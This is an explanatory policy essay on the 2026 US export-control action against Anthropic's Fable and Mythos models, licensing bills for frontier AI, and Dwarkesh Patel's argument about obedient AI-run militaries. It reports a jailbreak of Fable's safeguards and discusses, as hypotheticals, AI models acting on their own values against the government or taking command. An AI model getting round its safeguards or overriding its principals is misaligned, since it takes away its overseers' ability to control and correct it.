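Export control is the only weapons rule that the United States has applied to a leading model. A company needs a license from the State Department to sell missiles abroad, and the Commerce Department runs a similar system for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. These rules assume that an item moves from one country to another. But users abroad access models such as Claude remotely, while the weights stay in the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s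 Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary program for the most capable models, which it calls "covered frontier models." The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

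The order also says that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing by this order anyway, because the order cited no statute that would allow it.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

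*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and use it as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

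The government's account is plausible, since a vendor selling a new product may underestimate its risks. But CEPA notes that both the United States and Britain had reviewed Fable before its release. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order and linked it to the Pentagon's decision to drop Anthropic. These facts make the security explanation harder to accept without seeing the evidence, though they don't prove that the order was retaliation.

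The legal basis was shaky too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for certain exports. Such letters usually concern particular buyers who may be involved in weapons of mass destruction, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China but applied to foreigners from every country.

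It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can count, but only if that access "releases" the technology. A Fable user sees answers, not the weights or the code. The government's best reply is that a rival could train a copy of the model on enormous numbers of those answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of using this process, called distillation.

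But in a similar case, the export rules do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from the program to its source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, which would seem to include published model weights. An export rule can therefore apply to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, while exempting one that publishes its weights.

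Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable was back online the next day. By then, at the government's request, OpenAI had released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners. It waited until July for approval of a wider release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the supposedly voluntary program as a de facto licensing system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst kind of licensing, because the government had acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for danger.

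The administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary program in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, unlike the laws gun makers must follow, and outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

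### Three bills to control developers

By December 4, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would give the government firmer legal authority over advanced models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table draws on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

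| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must a developer do? | Take part in the tests, with no binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet government safety standards, including for models it uses only internally |
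| Other powers or duties | The least prescriptive of the three | Would formalize the administration's current approach | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to licensing, but unlike the gun law, it would license each release. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Smith's fear of a company with its own superintelligence, because it covers models that a company never sells. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Its emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, during which vendors could replace their models several times.

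These bills could make it harder for Eric to get a dangerous model from an American vendor. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills would not restrict what the Pentagon does with a model after its release. That would require a separate law, such as Schiff's HALO Act.

### Whether a license would make it easier to refuse the Pentagon

Licensing could give a vendor more bargaining power if only a few companies could meet the requirements, because the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives when one refused. A clear law would also make it harder for officials to withdraw a model because they disliked its maker. Anthropic wanted this protection. Days before the June letter arrived, Amodei had said the government should have the power to block dangerous models, as long as safeguards prevented "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

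But a license also lets the government threaten a vendor with much larger losses. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, but a vendor that cannot release its new model to anyone could lose most of its business. If a model earned most of its money in the four months before a competitor overtook it, even a 60-day delay could cost the vendor about half of that money. A vendor that expected such a delay might drop a limit on military use without any official having to ask. The James Madison Institute warns that any such "choke point" will become a tool of political power.

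The June order puts the Pentagon close to that choke point. The NSA, which decides whether a model belongs in the early-access program, is part of the department that wants to buy models without limits. There is no public evidence that officials used the export order to pressure Anthropic into giving up its two limits, and the company continued its lawsuits after it got Fable back. But Anthropic is a large company that can easily afford lawyers, and a smaller vendor might have given in.

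The three bills would let the Commerce Department block models. Commerce does not buy for the military, though it too answers to the president. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would further limit the administration's influence by having independent organizations do the testing. A vendor would still need a rule that its dealings with the military may not affect whether its models are blocked.

Gun law already works roughly this way. The statute lists what an applicant must show, gives the government 60 days to decide and lets a rejected applicant go to court. A company that meets the requirements gets its license even if it is unwilling to sell to the Army.

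## Dwarkesh Patel's argument about who will control an AI-run military and government

Dwarkesh Patel worries about a government whose AI obeys it at least as much as he worries about Noah Smith's warlords, who would be executives whose AI obeyed them. In his essay of March 11, 2026, he calls the ban on Anthropic "a warning shot." He is partly glad it happened, because it lets people discuss whom AI systems should obey before those systems do most of a government's work.

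### From a contract dispute to an obedient army

Patel wrote that the military was probably not yet using large language models for anything critical. But he predicted that within 20 years AIs would make up 99 percent of the workforce in the military, the government and private companies. These AIs would include police, engineers, senior advisers and robot soldiers.

Today a ruler needs many people to carry out an order, and some of them may refuse. Patel credits such refusals with preventing some of the biggest catastrophes in history. If AIs replace those people and always do as they are told, an official who wants to spy on opponents or fire on a crowd will need far less human cooperation.

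AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system follow someone's intentions. Patel points out that successful alignment would produce an army of perfectly obedient AI employees, so it matters a great deal whose intentions they follow. He thinks society has barely discussed this, partly because AI companies would rather not advertise that they control "a document that determines the preferences and character" of the future workforce.

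As models become more reliable, Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons will weaken but Patel's concern will grow, because a force that never misunderstands orders would also carry out illegal ones without error.

### What he grants the Pentagon

Patel accepts that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude, and says that as defense secretary he would probably have turned Anthropic down. He imagines Elon Musk negotiating a Starlink contract with a future Democratic administration. Musk reserves the right to cancel if he decides the military is using Starlink in a war Congress has not authorized. Patel thinks no military can give a company that power over technology its operations rely on, even if the condition sounds reasonable. Dean Ball likewise called canceling Anthropic's contract the rational response, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes.

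Patel objects to the attempt to destroy Anthropic for refusing the government's terms. He writes that Americans want to win the AI race with China so that free societies can defend themselves, and that a government that treats no company as truly private would defeat that purpose. He thinks his objection applies to elected governments too, because nobody has a duty to help an elected leader violate people's rights.

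He also expects such threats to stop working. Once AI is part of how companies build and run everything, a technology company forced to choose between its AI supplier and a small Pentagon contract may drop the Pentagon. So far, however, Anthropic has lost business because of the pressure. In 2026 a contractor could switch to another good model more easily than it could replace the Pentagon as a customer.

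### Whether AIs could do nearly all the work by 2046

Even in March, Patel's description of the present understated military use of AI. The military had already been using Claude in its operations, which makes his question more urgent.

His forecast is much less certain. The closest comparison is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and forecasters with unusually good records. Respondents predicted when most of the panel would agree that "artificial general intelligence" exists. To qualify, an AI system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would also have to be on sale for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

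The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. A straight line between the experts' two dates gives about a 41 percent chance by 2046, the end of Patel's 20 years. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century lowers that to about one in three.

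The survey asked what AI will be able to do, while Patel predicts how much work people will hand over to it, so the one-in-three figure is not the chance that his forecast comes true. Armies and agencies may take decades to adopt a system that already works. The survey also left out physical work, which includes most of what soldiers and police officers do on patrol. In these respects Patel expects much more than the experts were asked to predict. But his argument does not require an AI that beats top professionals in every occupation, because a robot that guards a building and follows orders would be enough.

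The forecasters may also have been too conservative. They expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks three to four hours long with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. However, an AI company is unusually easy to automate, and its engineers still decide what to build.

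Economists expect people to keep working even if AI improves very quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists still expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62 percent, and attributed only about half of that fall to AI.

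This could be compatible with Patel's workforce that is 99 percent AI, because his number could come true without anyone losing a job, if there were 99 AI workers for every human one. His argument depends less on the share than on whether officials could use force without the people who remain. Even if half of an army's members were human, its commanders could do this if those humans repaired trucks and ordered supplies.

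### How much protection refusal gives

Patel's two historical examples support his argument less than he suggests. He writes that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 because border guards refused to shoot people trying to escape. In fact, an East German official had mistakenly announced that people could leave immediately, and officers who faced huge crowds and had no clear orders opened the gates. Their restraint mattered, but they were not defying an order to shoot that night.

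Patel's other example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm, and there was no attack. He doubted a machine's report, whereas Patel's argument is mostly about people who understand an order and refuse it on principle. Petrov's case better supports Amodei, who wants people to check unreliable systems.

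A more relevant example comes from China in 1989, the same year the Wall fell, when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army court-martialed him, his troops went in under other commanders, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. His refusal did not protect the protesters, because the government could replace him. Human armies have carried out many terrible orders, so an AI that reliably refused the worst ones might be an improvement. It would have no career or family for a ruler to threaten.

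Still, a ruler who depends on people has to worry about how many will refuse, and that worry may keep him from giving some orders. He would not have that worry if he commanded machines that always obeyed him.

### An illegal order to an automated force

Suppose a president loses an election and orders a military unit to detain the officials who are about to certify the result. The unit consists of ten officers and 2,000 robots that all run the same AI model. Human soldiers would have a personal reason to hesitate, because under US court-martial rules they can't excuse a crime by saying they followed orders if they knew the order was illegal, or if any person of ordinary sense would have known.

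If the model obeys its user, the robots detain the officials. Some officers might refuse to pass on the order, but the president needs only one who agrees. In ordinary operations, obedience is useful because commanders need equipment that does what they tell it, and investigators need to know whom to hold responsible.

A model that obeys its developer might refuse such an order if the company had foreseen it and trained the model to reject it. Otherwise the company would have to intervene during the operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing with Claude Gov. If a company could intervene, its chief executive would in effect decide whether the election result stood. The president could threaten the chief executive beforehand. The chief executive might also support the president, or give the robots his own orders.

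A rule that the model must obey the law would not settle what it should do, even though the order is illegal. The president's lawyers could write a memorandum that declares an emergency and calls the arrests lawful, much as government lawyers once found that every American's phone records were "relevant" to an investigation. A court might reject the memorandum a week later, but if the model follows the government's reading until then, the arrests go ahead. If the model acts on its own reading instead, it overrules the executive branch on a legal question, and it could do the same when the government is right.

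A model with its own values could refuse regardless of what was in the memorandum. Patel leans toward this answer, though he admits it sounds like the pitch for "every sci-fi dystopia ever made." But the model may be wrong about the facts or have bad values. If it accepted a forged report that the officials had rigged the count, it might carry out the arrests to defend democracy, or refuse to protect the officials from a mob.

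Someone also has to choose the values. On Patel's podcast, Amodei suggested that companies write different constitutions for their models and users pick the one they prefer, an idea Patel likes. This could work for a person choosing an assistant, but the Pentagon would choose the model for a military force, and the officials facing arrest would have no say. The Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates" in an early version of its OpenAI contract, so it would probably pick a model that seldom refuses.

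Two thousand soldiers would also decide separately, so some might refuse an order even if most obeyed, whereas two thousand copies of one model would probably all respond the same way. The president's staff could test the order on a private copy first and reword it until the copy complied. The military could reduce this danger by using models from several vendors, as it now does on its classified networks, but only if the models differ in what they refuse.

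The safest arrangement is probably a model that follows its users in ordinary work and refuses clearly illegal orders, but does nothing beyond refusing, so that it cannot take command. Even this model could get people killed if it wrongly refused to shoot down a missile. Congress could also require a minimum number of people to take part in any use of force inside the United States, so that the officials' safety would not depend entirely on how a company had trained its model.

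### Companies as guardians

If a model's values come from its developer, a few companies would shape how the whole government behaves. It is not obvious that they would be safer guardians than the state, since their executives answer to investors rather than voters. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, and its public shareholders may care more about government sales than about its principles.

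Patel writes that "nobody is qualified to steward the development of superintelligence." He does not claim that companies deserve this trust, but he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would do better. He expects many companies to build advanced AI, and he relies on competition among them to keep any one from dictating to everyone else. He agrees that a company far enough ahead to take over the world should not stay in private hands.

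But Patel acknowledges that the competition that keeps one company from ruling also helps a government find a company that will obey. He thinks that if the leading companies refuse to help with mass surveillance, within about a year many others will be able to offer equally good models, and one of them will agree. He praises Anthropic's stand mainly because it may help establish a norm, like the one that developed after World War II against using nuclear weapons. He says that only laws and norms can keep the government from using AI to control the population.

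The comparison is hopeful, but other countries can usually tell when someone has used a nuclear weapon, while a government could secretly use AI to watch its citizens for years. A norm against such surveillance would need inspectors or employees willing to report it, and an automated agency would have fewer employees to do so.

### Safety rules as a tool of coercion

Patel thinks the AI safety movement, and Anthropic especially, has been naive about regulation. The company has suggested that the most advanced AI may eventually need oversight like that of nuclear power or finance. Patel accepts that careful companies need protection from careless competitors, but he fears that a government could interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk," "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" however it wants. Officials could call a model manipulative for criticizing the president's tariffs, or a threat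 to national security for refusing to help with surveillance. They could treat a model trained to refuse illegal military orders as an autonomy risk.

Later events support the last of these fears, since the D.C. Circuit counted the values trained into Claude as evidence of a supply chain risk. But officials acted against Anthropic under procurement law and export rules, not under an AI safety law. Patel also lists other ways to punish a company, including power plant permits, antitrust cases and pressure on its suppliers. Blocking safety laws would therefore still leave the government able to coerce AI companies.

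This is the best reply to him, and it supports narrow laws rather than none. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says some government action will be necessary but should be as "surgical" as possible. A law could define a dangerous ability by a published test, let courts review each decision quickly, and forbid regulators from treating a model's refusal of a government request as a danger. The licensing bills now before Congress would be safer with a clause like that.

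Patel would ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and restrict how the government itself may use it. He notes that when factories could make chemical weapons, societies banned particular weapons and uses rather than giving governments control of all industry. But a ban on cyberattacks would do little to stop thieves from stealing a model before anyone has used it, or to stop a model from starting to build its own successor without supervision. Preventing these dangers would require rules about how companies develop AI, which a hostile official could more easily abuse. Patel admits that he does not know how to design a regulator that such an official would not be tempted to misuse.

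### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about the related question of whether people should stay in charge at all once AI is much more intelligent than they are. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

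Executives at other companies had been criticizing the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea," according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, calls the expectation of a handover to AI the industry's "silent consensus." As The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, he said in an October lecture that people share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one such person at a large AI lab, who did not want an AI to rule humanity but could see no other outcome and feared extinction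 more.

Amodei replied on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes," and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating "slogans like 'human control and agency'" without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story.

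The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them fit his distinction. When he said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, he could have meant tasks like driving. A passage in a 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because it describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to the systems' own judgment of what deserves a reward. That is close to governing, though he presented it as only one possibility. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

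In a military, there is little difference between performing a task and governing. A robot that guards a government building is performing a task, but if its orders change and it starts deciding which legislators may enter, it is helping to govern. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. The same weapons could give a president an obedient force to use at home, which is what Patel fears.

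His rivals' position is also incomplete, because "human control" does not specify which humans are in control. The robots that detained the election officials would be under human control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits might keep an AI from taking power for itself, but a country's president could use much less capable machines to detain a few officials.
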